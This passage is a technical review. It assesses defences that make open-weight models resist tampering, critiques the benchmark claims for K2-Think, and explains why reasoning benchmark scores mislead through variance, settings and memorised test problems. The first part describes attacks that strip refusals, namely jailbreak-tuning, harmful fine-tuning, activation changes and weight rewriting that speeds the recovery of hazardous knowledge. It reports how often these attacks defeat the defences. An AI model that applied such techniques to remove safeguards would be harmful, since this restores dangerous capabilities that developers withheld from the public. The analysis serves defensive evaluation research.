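Tamper-resistant training often leaves hazardous knowledge in the model and tries to preserve its refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two leading methods. TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) repeatedly simulates a short fine-tuning attack during training, checks how the attacked copy responds, and adjusts the original weights so that the attacked copy would still tend to refuse. SEAM tries to arrange the weights so that any step towards harmful answers also reduces the model's general competence, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is no longer much use.

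Kuo and colleagues found that simpler changes, which need no further training, raised attack success rates against models with these defences from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. In response they propose ART, which developers can add to an existing defence. It builds a simulated version of one such change into the training, much as TAR does with fine-tuning. They report that ART lowers the success of the simpler attacks by 10% to 20%. Even a 20-point reduction from the highest rate they found would leave the attack succeeding about three times in four.

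The broadest comparison of such defences is TamperBench, from Hossain and colleagues. It counts only attacks that leave a model with at least 90% of its MMLU-Pro score. Other researchers had trained five of its 21 models to resist tampering, all of them versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TamperBench tested each model against nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, as a careless business might, and six trained it on harmful data. The last altered the model's internal activations while it ran, without changing its weights.

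The limit on lost ability is a good idea, but its measurement is slightly noisy. Hossain and colleagues used only 560 of the MMLU-Pro questions to save computation. For a model that scores 45%, the limit allows a loss of 4.5 percentage points, and chance alone can move a score on 560 questions by about four points either way. Using the same questions before and after an attack reduces this error. They also checked that MMLU-Pro is a reasonable proxy for other tests. When the MMLU-Pro score fell by a tenth or more, scores on mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by at least a tenth in 79% to 89% of cases.

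Jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with ideas from jailbreaks, was usually the most damaging attack. One version was the most damaging for 14 of the 21 models, with an average harmfulness score of 0.84 out of 1. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data scored slightly lower, at 0.81 to 0.82 depending on how many of the weights the attacker changed. Changing activations had comparatively little effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

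The models themselves were harder to rank, because all the undefended models of that size reached between 0.86 and 0.90 under the most effective attack on each. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, versions with further training after pretraining resisted attack slightly better than the base versions, but among Meta's Llama 3 models they did slightly worse. In a smaller set of tests, greater size gave no protection either. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 under an attack that took its 8-billion-parameter counterpart to 0.83.

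Only two of the five strengthened models showed any improvement, and the table compares them with the undefended original.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst harmfulness after tampering | MMLU-Pro score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | about 0.45 |
| CRL, a variant of circuit breaking | 0.87 | about 0.45 |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 0.18 |

CRL helped mainly against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the CRL-defended model had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. TAR reduced the worst result by 0.12, but the model lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score before anyone had attacked it. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and some came from ignoring the required answer format. A developer using TAR would give up much of the model's usefulness for a safeguard that attackers can still mostly defeat.

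### Why thousands of steps became several hundred

Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstood harmful fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues know of no defence of this kind that lasted more than several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attacked it.

Part of this gap arises because one number counts training steps and the other counts examples, and each step processes several examples. At 16 examples per step, the batch size O'Brien and colleagues used, 10,000 examples take 625 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both numbers in steps, which makes the drop look larger than it is.

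A defence can look stronger in its inventors' tests than in outside ones, partly because each group chooses its own attacks. The inventors usually train the defence against a narrow range of attacks and then test it against similar ones. An outside tester can change the learning rate, the data or the whole method, and often needs to find only one combination that breaks the defence. Casper and colleagues note that safeguards which hold against some forms of tampering fail against others.

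TamperBench tests whether defences that resist a weak attack also resist a stronger one. Because several defences had been designed for weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues limited one of their attacks to at most 64 steps and made only 2% of its training data harmful. They then tuned two defences, including Booster, to resist this weaker attack. On one Qwen3 model, Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After the full attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 in every configuration they tried. Booster's inventors could accurately report good results against the attacker they had assumed, but someone who downloads a model can use the stronger attack.

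The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also calls for caution, because the researchers who built the filter chose the attacks. They tried to make the attacks demanding, and say they used more steps and more distinct examples than any comparable study they reviewed. TamperBench could also be used on models meant to lack certain knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues concentrated on models meant to refuse, so their published tests don't check the *Deep Ignorance* result.

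### Mutual information and recovery time

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) raise a different challenge to the filtering result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that removing all information about a hazardous subject from a model does not guarantee that an attacker will need a long time to put it back. Their argument depends on a quantity called mutual information.

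The mutual information between two things is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, measured in bits, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. A photograph of the landed coin removes all of it, so the mutual information is one bit. It would be zero if the photograph showed a different coin.

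If a developer filters out a hazardous dataset completely, and nothing else in the training depended on that particular dataset, the mutual information between the weights and the dataset is zero. An attacker would not necessarily have to start from nothing, though, because recovery time depends on how the weights respond to further training. Mutual information measures only how much the released weights reveal about the dataset, and two models with the same mutual information can respond very differently to further training.

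Rosati and colleagues show this with a model with only two weights, $a$ and $b$. The input $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer $Y$ equals $X$, and the model's output is $abX$. If the developer releases the model with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, its output is always zero. That output reveals nothing about the correct answer, so the mutual information between the two is zero.

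An attacker now fine-tunes the model to reduce its squared error, which for this task is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab - 1)^2$$

Each step moves the weights against the slope of $L$. At the released values, the slope with respect to $a$ is $(ab-1)b = -1$, and the slope with respect to $b$ is $(ab-1)a = 0$. With a step size of 1, $a$ rises from 0 to 1 and $b$ stays at 1. After this one step, the model outputs $X$ and is right every time.

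If the developer had released the model with both weights at zero, the output would still always be zero, and so would the mutual information. But both slopes would also be zero, so this method of training would never change the weights. Recovery can therefore take one step or never happen, even when the mutual information is the same. Any guarantee based on mutual information alone has to cover both cases, so it can't rule out recovery in one step.

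The weight $b = 1$ represents something useful that the model learned from harmless data. A real model that has learned ordinary biology may likewise be close to learning hazardous biology, even if its training data contained no hazardous documents.

The same reasoning applies to large models, because an attacker can, with little compute, rewrite a model's weights before training so that all of its outputs stay the same but it learns at a different speed. Rosati and colleagues did this to a small model that had unlearned a classification task. The model needed 280 steps to recover the task before the rewrite and 25 after it, though this was a single run.

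They then rewrote the strongly filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, and fine-tuned each version for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio. The table shows averages over three runs, except in the last column, which shows medians.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Steps to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
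| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rewriting, the filtered model learned the training questions as well as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had seen all the hazardous text, yet once slowed, it looked more resistant than the filtered model did as released. Rosati and colleagues conclude in their introduction that the tamper resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artefact of how the weights happened to represent the model.

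The mathematics is sound, and it rules out certifying a model as tamper-resistant just because its developer removed the data. But the experiment doesn't fully support the conclusion about *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues never claimed a guarantee based on mutual information. They reported the results of a much longer attack, and 293 steps is about 3% of theirs. Accuracy on the training questions can also come from memorising them. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of recovered knowledge, the rewritten filtered model was still six points behind the unfiltered one. That gap could be due to chance, since there were three runs and standard deviations of up to five points.

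The main comparison is also uneven, because it tests a sped-up filtered model against an unfiltered model in its original form. A fair test, by the researchers' own argument, should use the fastest-learning form of each model, because an attacker would. Slowing down the unfiltered model shows that slow recovery need not come from missing knowledge, but it is not a defence, since an attacker could reverse the change.

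Later in the paper, Rosati and colleagues are more careful, limiting their conclusion to these runs and this amount of training and saying that filtering may still slow an attack. Tse and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still rank filtering among the most durable defences available, though not as a complete one. A more decisive experiment would speed up both models as far as possible, run the full 10,000 steps on scientific text, and then test both models on facts that were not presented as questions and answers in the attacker's data.

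## Checking a parameter-efficiency claim: the case of K2-Think

When K2-Think came out in September 2025, MBZUAI (2025) announced that the 32-billion-parameter system outperformed "flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger". In the technical report, Cheng and colleagues say that K2-Think matches or surpasses larger models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1, and they base this mainly on competition mathematics. DeepSeek V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many as K2-Think, but gpt-oss-120b has less than four times as many.

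A model is parameter-efficient if it performs well for its number of parameters. This matters mostly because a smaller model needs less memory, so it runs on cheaper hardware and more people can use it. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know whether the model produced the score by itself, and whether the parameter count covers everything that helped to produce it.

The claim doesn't extend far beyond mathematics. K2-Think scored 71.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, against 77.0% for gpt-oss-120b and 79.5% for DeepSeek V3.1. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it scored 64.0%, and the two larger models scored 74.5% and 66.6%. Cheng and colleagues also misquote one of their own coding results. They write that K2-Think significantly outperformed the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which they say scored 42.20% on LiveCodeBench. Their table gives gpt-oss-20b 73.22%,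 so K2-Think was nine points behind. (The 42.20% belongs to Qwen3-30B-A3B, a different model.)

### The system behind the scores

K2-Think's published scores come from the full system, with its outside planner and selector, not from the downloadable model alone. The planner picks out the key concepts in a question and writes a short plan, but the developers stop it from giving an answer or any reasoning. The selector compares two of K2-Think's three answers, discards the one it judges worse, and compares the other with the third. Each question therefore takes six language model calls: one for the plan, three for the answers and two for the comparisons.

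Cheng and colleagues don't name the outside models in the report or give their sizes. The selector's identity matters most, because a model that is good at mathematics could solve the problem itself and pick whichever answer agrees with its own. Part of the score would then reflect the selector's ability. If the selector were weak, more of the score would be due to K2-Think.

The rival models each answered once, without a plan. The developers describe every result as an average of 16 independent pass@1 evaluations, but for K2-Think they counted the whole six-call process as one attempt. On the model's Hugging Face page, Cheng and colleagues list the same scores as pass@1 for a 32-billion-parameter model. In July 2026 the page still did not mention the planner, the three answers or the selector. Someone who downloads the weights and asks each question once should expect about 78% on the 2025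 AIME, rather than the listed 81%, and about 66% on the 2025 Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), rather than the listed 74%.

The developers tried more than 30 system prompts, a range of temperatures and several other ways of using extra computation before they settled on this design. They don't say which questions they used to compare these options. If they used the benchmarks in the final table, the chosen design's scores there would be inflated, though probably only slightly, because most of the alternatives made little difference.

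### Recalculating the mathematics score

Cheng and colleagues base the headline on four sets of problems. Three have 30 questions each: the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and the February 2025 HMMT. The fourth, Omni-MATH-HARD, has 173 olympiad problems from the two highest difficulty levels of a larger collection. The developers combine them in a micro-average, which pools all 263 questions:

$$\frac{30 \times 90.83 + 30 \times 81.24 + 30 \times 73.75 + 173 \times 60.73}{263} = 67.99$$

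gpt-oss-120b scores 67.20 by the same method, and DeepSeek V3.1 scores 64.43. So K2-Think is ahead of both, as claimed, but its lead over gpt-oss-120b amounts to about two questions out of 263.

The developers also tested the trained model without the planner or the selector. They report its score on each set of problems but not its micro-average, which works out to 63.6. The table below compares this model with the full system and four rivals. The second column of scores is a macro-average, which weights the four sets equally, and the last column excludes Omni-MATH-HARD. All figures except the published micro-averages are calculated from the developers' results.

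| Model | Micro-average | Macro-average | Average without Omni-MATH-HARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, full system | 68.0 | 76.6 | 81.9 |
| K2-Think, model alone | 63.6 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 65.8 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.2 | 78.5 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.4 | 77.8 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 63.0 | 70.2 | 74.7 |

By itself, the model scores below both of the larger models in the headline claim. K2-Think needs both the plan and best-of-3 to take the lead, since its micro-average is 66.0 with only the plan and 66.9 with only best-of-3, both below that of gpt-oss-120b.

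K2-Think's lead also depends on the type of average. With the four sets weighted equally, even the full system drops below gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V3.1. Both averages are reasonable. The micro-average weights every question equally, so luck on a 30-question test affects it less, while the macro-average keeps one large set from deciding the result. Omni-MATH-HARD makes up 66% of the questions and is the only set on which K2-Think beat DeepSeek V3.1. K2-Think also beat gpt-oss-120b on that set and, by about one point, on the 2024 AIME, but lost to it on both 2025 competitions. Because K2-Think leads under only one of the two averages, the results support "competitive with" better than "surpassing".

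NVIDIA's Nemotron-32B is the most useful comparison for judging K2-Think's training. It has the same number of parameters, and NVIDIA built it on the instruction-tuned version of K2-Think's base model and released it in July 2025, about two months before K2-Think. Without its planner and best-of-3 selection, K2-Think scored lower than Nemotron on all four sets of problems, although the differences on the 2024 AIME and HMMT were under one point. With them, it scored higher on three of the four. The developers' training recipe therefore did about as well as an existing one or slightly worse, and K2-Think's advantage came from the planner and the selection step. Neither depends on K2-Think's weights, so Nemotron might have gained just as much from them.

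### The objections from ETH Zurich

In a published critique of K2-Think, researchers at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab also challenged the data behind its scores. They found that the model's training data contained at least 87 of the 173 Omni-MATH-HARD problems and about 22% of the LiveCodeBench problems that Cheng and colleagues had used to evaluate it. The researchers could check for this overlap because the model had been trained on public datasets.

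The Omni-MATH finding is the most damaging objection, because K2-Think's lead in mathematics depends heavily on that set. If training on those 87 problems helped the system solve just three more of them, its lead over gpt-oss-120b would disappear. Ten more would account for its lead over DeepSeek V3.1. Training on the problems could easily produce gains of that size, especially if the training data included worked solutions as well as final answers.

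The overlap does not prove that K2-Think benefited, and its rivals may have had the same advantage. Omni-MATH has been public since 2024, and neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published its training data, so outsiders cannot search it for the same overlap. Such overlap is much easier to detect when a developer trains on public data. The best check would be to rescore every model on only the problems that were not in K2-Think's training data, of which there are at most 86. Cheng and colleagues ran each problem 16 times, so they could do this from their existing results if they kept them.

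The overlap on LiveCodeBench matters less to the headline claim, because K2-Think trailed gpt-oss-120b by more than ten points on that test even with any advantage from problems it had seen before. But the overlap weakens the developers' broader claim that K2-Think performs well across subjects.

Contamination may also affect the 2024 AIME, the only other set on which K2-Think beat gpt-oss-120b. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports strong signs that the exam's questions were in language models' training data. Contamination could have raised the rivals' scores too, and K2-Think's could have come from its base model as well as its later training. The Decoder describes a study in which a smaller, specialised model from the same Qwen2.5 family as K2-Think's base model completed more than half of the truncated problems it was given from another mathematics benchmark.

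The lab also objected to the unequal sampling, since K2-Think had three answers and a selector while its rivals had one answer each. In the recalculation above, this advantage and the plan together added 4.4 points to K2-Think's score, more than five times its lead over gpt-oss-120b.

Another objection was that the developers had tested some rivals at weaker settings or in older versions. In their report, Cheng and colleagues say they ran GPT-5 and o3 at high reasoning effort, but they don't give the effort level for gpt-oss-120b, which also lets users choose one. They do disclose that they used the original DeepSeek R1 and left out its later version because they considered it similar to V3.1.

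Even identical settings can favour one model. The developers capped every answer at 64,000 tokens. On Omni-MATH-HARD, Qwen3-235B-A22B averaged almost 46,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for the answers K2-Think's system returned, so Qwen3 probably hit the limit more often. An answer cut off before its conclusion would normally count as wrong.

The SRI Lab reran K2-Think on MathArena, the lab's own benchmark, and disputed the claim that the model matched much larger models. MathArena tests models on recurring competitions as soon as new problems come out, before models can train on them. That protection is weaker for K2-Think on the February 2025 competitions, because the model came out about seven months later. The rerun is still a valuable check on the settings and sampling, because the developer did not choose them.

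Cheng and colleagues kept the headline comparison in a revised version of their report, but MBZUAI acted on the contamination problem when it built the next model.

### What the parameter count leaves out

The developers plot each model's mathematics score against its total number of parameters, which is a poor guide to how much computation an answer takes. A better estimate adds up the work of every model that contributes:

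$$C \approx 2 \sum_i N_i T_i$$

Here $N_i$ is the number of active parameters in model $i$, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens it generates. The factor of 2 reflects the roughly one multiplication and one addition per token that involve each active parameter. The formula omits some computation, including processing the prompt, but it is accurate enough to compare models' compute when the differences are large.

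The table applies the formula to Omni-MATH-HARD, using 32 billion active parameters for K2-Think, 22 billion for Qwen3-235B-A22B, and the average answer lengths that Cheng and colleagues report.

| | Total parameters | Tokens per problem | Operations per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Think, model alone | 32 billion | 34,042 | 2.2 quadrillion | 56.7% |
| K2-Think, full system | 32 billion, plus helpers | about 90,000, plus helpers | 5.8 quadrillion, plus helpers | 60.7% |
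| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 45,701 | 2.0 quadrillion | 56.9% |

In the first row, K2-Think alone got almost the same score as Qwen3 with about a seventh of the parameters and a similar amount of arithmetic, which is a real achievement. The result on the 2025 AIME was similar, with K2-Think about two points ahead. Subject to the doubts about contamination and Qwen3's settings, these results support the modest claim that K2-Think needs much less memory than Qwen3 for comparable mathematics, but not less computation.

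The full system did better than Qwen3, but it used nearly three times as much arithmetic, even without counting the helpers. Cheng and colleagues count only the answer the system returns, which averaged 30,050 tokens. The 90,000-token figure is an estimate that assumes the two discarded answers were about as long.

This way of counting also affects the developers' claim that planning shortens K2-Think's answers by up to nearly 12%. The returned answer is shorter, but on Omni-MATH-HARD the system generates roughly 2.6 times as many tokens as the model alone. The plan may also not be the cause of the shorter answers. The developers compared the model alone with the full system, which includes the selector, and a selector that tends to pick shorter answers would produce the same result. They could separate the two effects by reporting the length of answers written with a plan but without selection.

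A comparison with gpt-oss-120b would be less favourable to K2-Think, which has a quarter as many parameters but, as released, has no clear advantage in computation or memory. OpenAI's model is also a mixture of experts, with far fewer active parameters than Qwen3, and it averaged about 35,000 tokens per problem, so it needs much less arithmetic than K2-Think even when K2-Think answers only once. In its standard format, K2-Think would usually need an 80-gigabyte processor. gpt-oss-120b needs the same size, because OpenAI stores most of its weights in a compressed format. A user could compress K2-Think too, perhaps with some loss of quality.

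Separately, the developers report that their hosted service generates about 2,000 tokens per second, ten times as fast as a typical cloud service, so a 32,000-token answer takes 16 seconds instead of 160. The speed comes from specialised Cerebras hardware, which keeps all of the model's weights in memory on a single very large chip, and from speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. Someone running a downloaded copy on an ordinary processor won't get that speed.

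Training costs are the hardest to compare, because K2-Think's developers did only the last part of the training. Alibaba had already paid to train the base model, and another team had generated the worked solutions that K2-Think learned to imitate. The imitation stage seems to have contributed most of K2-Think's mathematical ability. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved the imitation-trained model's score on the 2024 AIME by only about 5%. Applying it directly to the base model improved the score by nearly 40%, but the resulting model still scored well below the imitation-trained one. On the 2025 AIME, K2-Think scored about 72% after imitation, 78% after reinforcement learning and 81% with the planner and selector.

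The developers don't give the total computation for any of these stages. K2-Think was probably cheap for its makers to develop, and the recipe is useful to other teams that want to build on an existing model. But that doesn't mean a small model of this quality is cheap to train from scratch.

### What K2 Think V2 changed

K2 Think V2 has more than twice as many parameters as the first version. MBZUAI compared it mainly with other small and medium-sized open models, so the case for it no longer rests on the claim that a small model can beat a much larger one. V2 is clearly stronger in mathematics. According to MBZUAI's model card, it scored 90.4% on the 2025 AIME and 84.8% on HMMT, averaged over 16 runs. The first version's full system scored 81.2% and 73.8%.

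The improvement is much smaller outside mathematics. V2 scored about two points higher than the first version on GPQA-Diamond, at 73.0%, and slightly lower on Humanity's Last Exam, at 9.5%. The card gives no score for Omni-MATH-HARD or LiveCodeBench, the two benchmarks on which the SRI Lab had found overlap, so the published figures don't show how V2 performs on the disputed tests after the training data was cleaned.

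MBZUAI says it "fully decontaminated" V2's reinforcement-learning data, meaning it removed material that overlapped with the tests. It lists this among its improvements to Guru, the dataset it used for the first version, which suggests that the earlier data had not gone through the same cleaning. The announcement doesn't mention the ETH Zurich critique, explain how MBZUAI decontaminated the data or say how many problems it removed. It does say the new dataset is public, so outsiders can repeat the search that found overlap in the first version's data.

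Outsiders could not inspect the pretraining data of the first version's base model, because Alibaba has not published it. The technical report for V2's base model, *K2-V2* (2025), describes a release that includes the complete training data, so an outsider with enough storage and computing power could also search that data for test questions. This makes contamination much easier to detect than in a model released with weights alone, though it doesn't show that V2's scores are free of it.

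MBZUAI's comparisons have also become more informative. The results table on the base model's Hugging Face page, *K2 V2*, labels models with their size, whether they are dense, and in some cases whether they had reinforcement learning. It has separate columns for K2-V2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, so readers can avoid comparing a model thinking at length with one told to answer quickly.

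Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, also ran V2 on several tests, and MBZUAI published some of the results. V2 scored four points higher overall than K2-V2. MBZUAI attributes this largely to a fall in the hallucination rate from 89% to 52% and a rise from 33% to 53% on reasoning over long documents. These figures are more credible than a developer's own tests because an outside company ran the model. They are also less flattering than a headline about competition mathematics, since a hallucination rate of 52% is still high.

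MBZUAI uses these results to make a different kind of efficiency claim, that V2 is at the "pareto frontier" of intelligence and openness among open-weight reasoning models. This means that no other model in the comparison is better on one measure without being worse on the other. Artificial Analysis ranks V2 joint first for openness, so a more capable model with unpublished training data would not displace it from this frontier. The outside evaluation therefore supports a claim that V2 is capable for such an open model, which is an easier standard to meet than performance per parameter.

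The published results from Artificial Analysis don't confirm the AIME and HMMT scores, which MBZUAI labels pass@1. The V2 card doesn't mention a planner or selector, but neither did the card for the first version, whose scores depended on both. An outsider could check the scores by running the released weights on the same 60 problems, taking one answer per attempt and averaging over 16 runs.

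## Why benchmark scores for reasoning models mislead

An outsider who reran K2 Think V2 on those 60 problems would almost certainly get a slightly different score from MBZUAI's, even if neither side made a mistake. Some of these differences come from chance and others from the test settings. Even a perfectly repeatable score can mislead if the model saw the problems during training.

### How much a 30-question contest can measure

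Each question in a 30-question contest such as the AIME is worth 3.3 percentage points. If the questions count as a random sample of those the organisers might have set, the standard-error formula for refusal tests also applies. For a model that solves half of such problems, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 30} \approx 0.091$, so a 95% interval extends about 18 points either way. For a model that solves 80%, it extends about 14 points.

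In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine reasoning models, each with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, 20 times on AIME 2024, the 40-question AMC 2023 and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts the model's random choices. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because chance can't produce a standard deviation much above 9 points on AIME 2024's 30 questions. In their later results, the standard deviation on AIME 2024 is mostly between 3 and 8 points, still enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

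Averages became much steadier by ten runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues treat that as the minimum for a small test. But averaging removes only part of the error. For example, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of about 8.3 points for one run, so the choice of questions must contribute about 6.7 of them (the two parts add as squares). With $K$ runs, the total is

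$$\text{SE}_K = \sqrt{6.7^2 + \frac{4.8^2}{K}}$$

Averaging ten runs reduces this uncertainty only to 6.9 points. The part that comes from rerunning the same exam falls much further, from 4.8 points to 1.5. Averaging therefore makes a score repeatable but does little to show how the model would do on another year's exam. As with refusal tests, comparing two models on the same questions helps more.

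### Sampling settings, token limits and reading the answer

Two settings control how randomly a model picks each word. Temperature sets how often it departs from the most likely word, and top-p excludes the least likely words. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, average scores changed by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed them by up to 8. The developers whose models they surveyed had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 runs.

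Hardware and software can also affect scores. One 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters, though part of that spread was probably chance. One model scored 26.6% under both of two popular evaluation programs, while another scored 22.2% under one and 17.7% under the other. Each of these percentages is an average of only three runs, so that difference could also be chance.

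The surveyed developers also set token limits between 3,000 and about 32,800, and lower limits hurt performance most on problems that need long solutions. Responses that came close to a 32,000-token limit were almost always wrong. Even among responses that finished normally, longer ones were wrong more often, so a higher limit would fix only some of the long responses that failed.

A program scores each response by finding the model's answer in the text and checking whether it equals the official one, which may be written differently (0.5 and 1/2, for instance). If a model always writes its answer to one question in a form the program misreads, every run loses 3.3 points, and averaging the runs doesn't correct the error. For MathArena, Balunović and colleagues wrote a parser that converts answers into algebraic expressions before comparing them. A language model judges the same answers separately,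 and a person reviews any disagreement. The researchers also check by hand when the right answer appears in the reasoning trace but the parser failed to extract it.

### Weak baselines and shrinking gains

Researchers measure the gain from training by comparing a model's scores before and after, so the gain looks bigger if the first score is too low. A common cause of a low first score is the chat template, the fixed formatting that marks where a user's message begins and ends. Qwen's base models were not trained with it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that adding the template cut the MATH-500 scores of two of these models by about 20 to 28 points. Further training with the template can recover much of that loss without making the model any better at mathematics.

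Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under the same conditions, with ten runs on each AIME. Several teams had applied reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model. The table gives average scores, with the change from that model's score in brackets.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 (+0.2) | 21.3 (−1.0) |
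| Open-RS2 | 31.3 (+2.6) | 22.7 (+0.4) |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 (+1.0) | 24.7 (+2.4) |
| II-Thought | 32.0 (+3.3) | 24.0 (+1.7) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 (+6.0) | 24.0 (+1.7) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 (+7.6) | 27.0 (+4.7) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 (+8.3) | 30.3 (+8.0) |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but the retest found no statistically significant improvement. Hochlehnert and colleagues consider DeepScaleR the only model in this group with robust gains across benchmarks. That may be slightly too strict, since with ten runs each, STILL-3's gain on AIME 2024 and FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 both exceed two standard errors. However, one such result among this many comparisons could easily be due to chance.

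Reinforcement learning did more for base models, which start from a lower level. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% on MATH-500 to between 76% and 80%, depending on the method, but Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%. Two of the reinforcement learning methods added 7 and 10 points on AIME 2024 but almost none on AIME 2025. Gains from training on another model's worked solutions held up better. OpenThinker, which was trained this way, scored about 18 points above its starting model on both exams.

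### Memorised problems in Qwen2.5

Gains that appear on an old exam and vanish on a new one suggest that the model had already seen the old one. Wu and colleagues tested this by showing models the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. A model that has never seen a problem will rarely guess the exact wording of the rest. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest exactly.

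| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen gave the right final answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, even though most of them could not be solved from the text shown. Llama got 2.4% right. On LiveMathBench, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, Qwen got 2% right and Llama 1%.

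When shown 80% of each problem, even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems word for word, although the exam took place after the model's release. The endings of contest problems are often formulaic, so the results at 60% are stronger evidence of memorisation. Qwen still completed 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems when shown only 40% of each one.

### Why random rewards seemed to help

The memorisation study investigated why rewarding a model's answers at random can raise its benchmark score. In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards. Random rewards did little for Llama or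 the fully open OLMo models, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with problems the model could not have memorised. They generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers were long decimals, they gave partial credit for coming close. Correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

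They attribute part of the earlier gains to the chat template, which had lowered the model's score. Random-reward training brought it back to roughly what the model could already reach without the template. They argue that the rest of the gains came from the model recalling memorised answers. The training method limits how much one update can change a word's probability, for example to within 20% of its old value. A word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before the limit applies. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so it never applies. Random rewards push words up and down equally often, but the limit restrains increases only for less likely words, so the most likely words drift upwards. In a model that has memorised a benchmark, those words often form the right answer.

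Other researchers have since confirmed the memorisation. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the truncated-problem test and found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the newer Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo. Two of these researchers work at Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so the finding does not come only from Qwen's competitors. The team also found a group of layers that seems to trigger the recall, and could strengthen or suppress the gains by adjusting those layers. But they treated every question the model began answering correctly during training as leaked, which assumes part of what they wanted to show.

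It is less certain that memorisation explains all of the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the limit on updates applied to at most 0.2% of words when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the score often improved with the limit switched off. This is evidence against the drift explanation, but not necessarily against memorisation. They also got gains from random rewards with Alibaba's QwQ-32B and a version of Llama trained on R1's output, but neither result clearly rules out memorisation. By their own account, the Llama version's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, and an earlier QwQ model did suspiciously well on AIME 2024 in MathArena's tests.

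In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence, using newly generated arithmetic problems and OLMo models saved at different stages of training. They trained two of these saved versions on identical answers with identical random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9, so something other than leaked problems must have helped. The best run can exaggerate the effect, however. In another setup, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80% in its best run but gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs.

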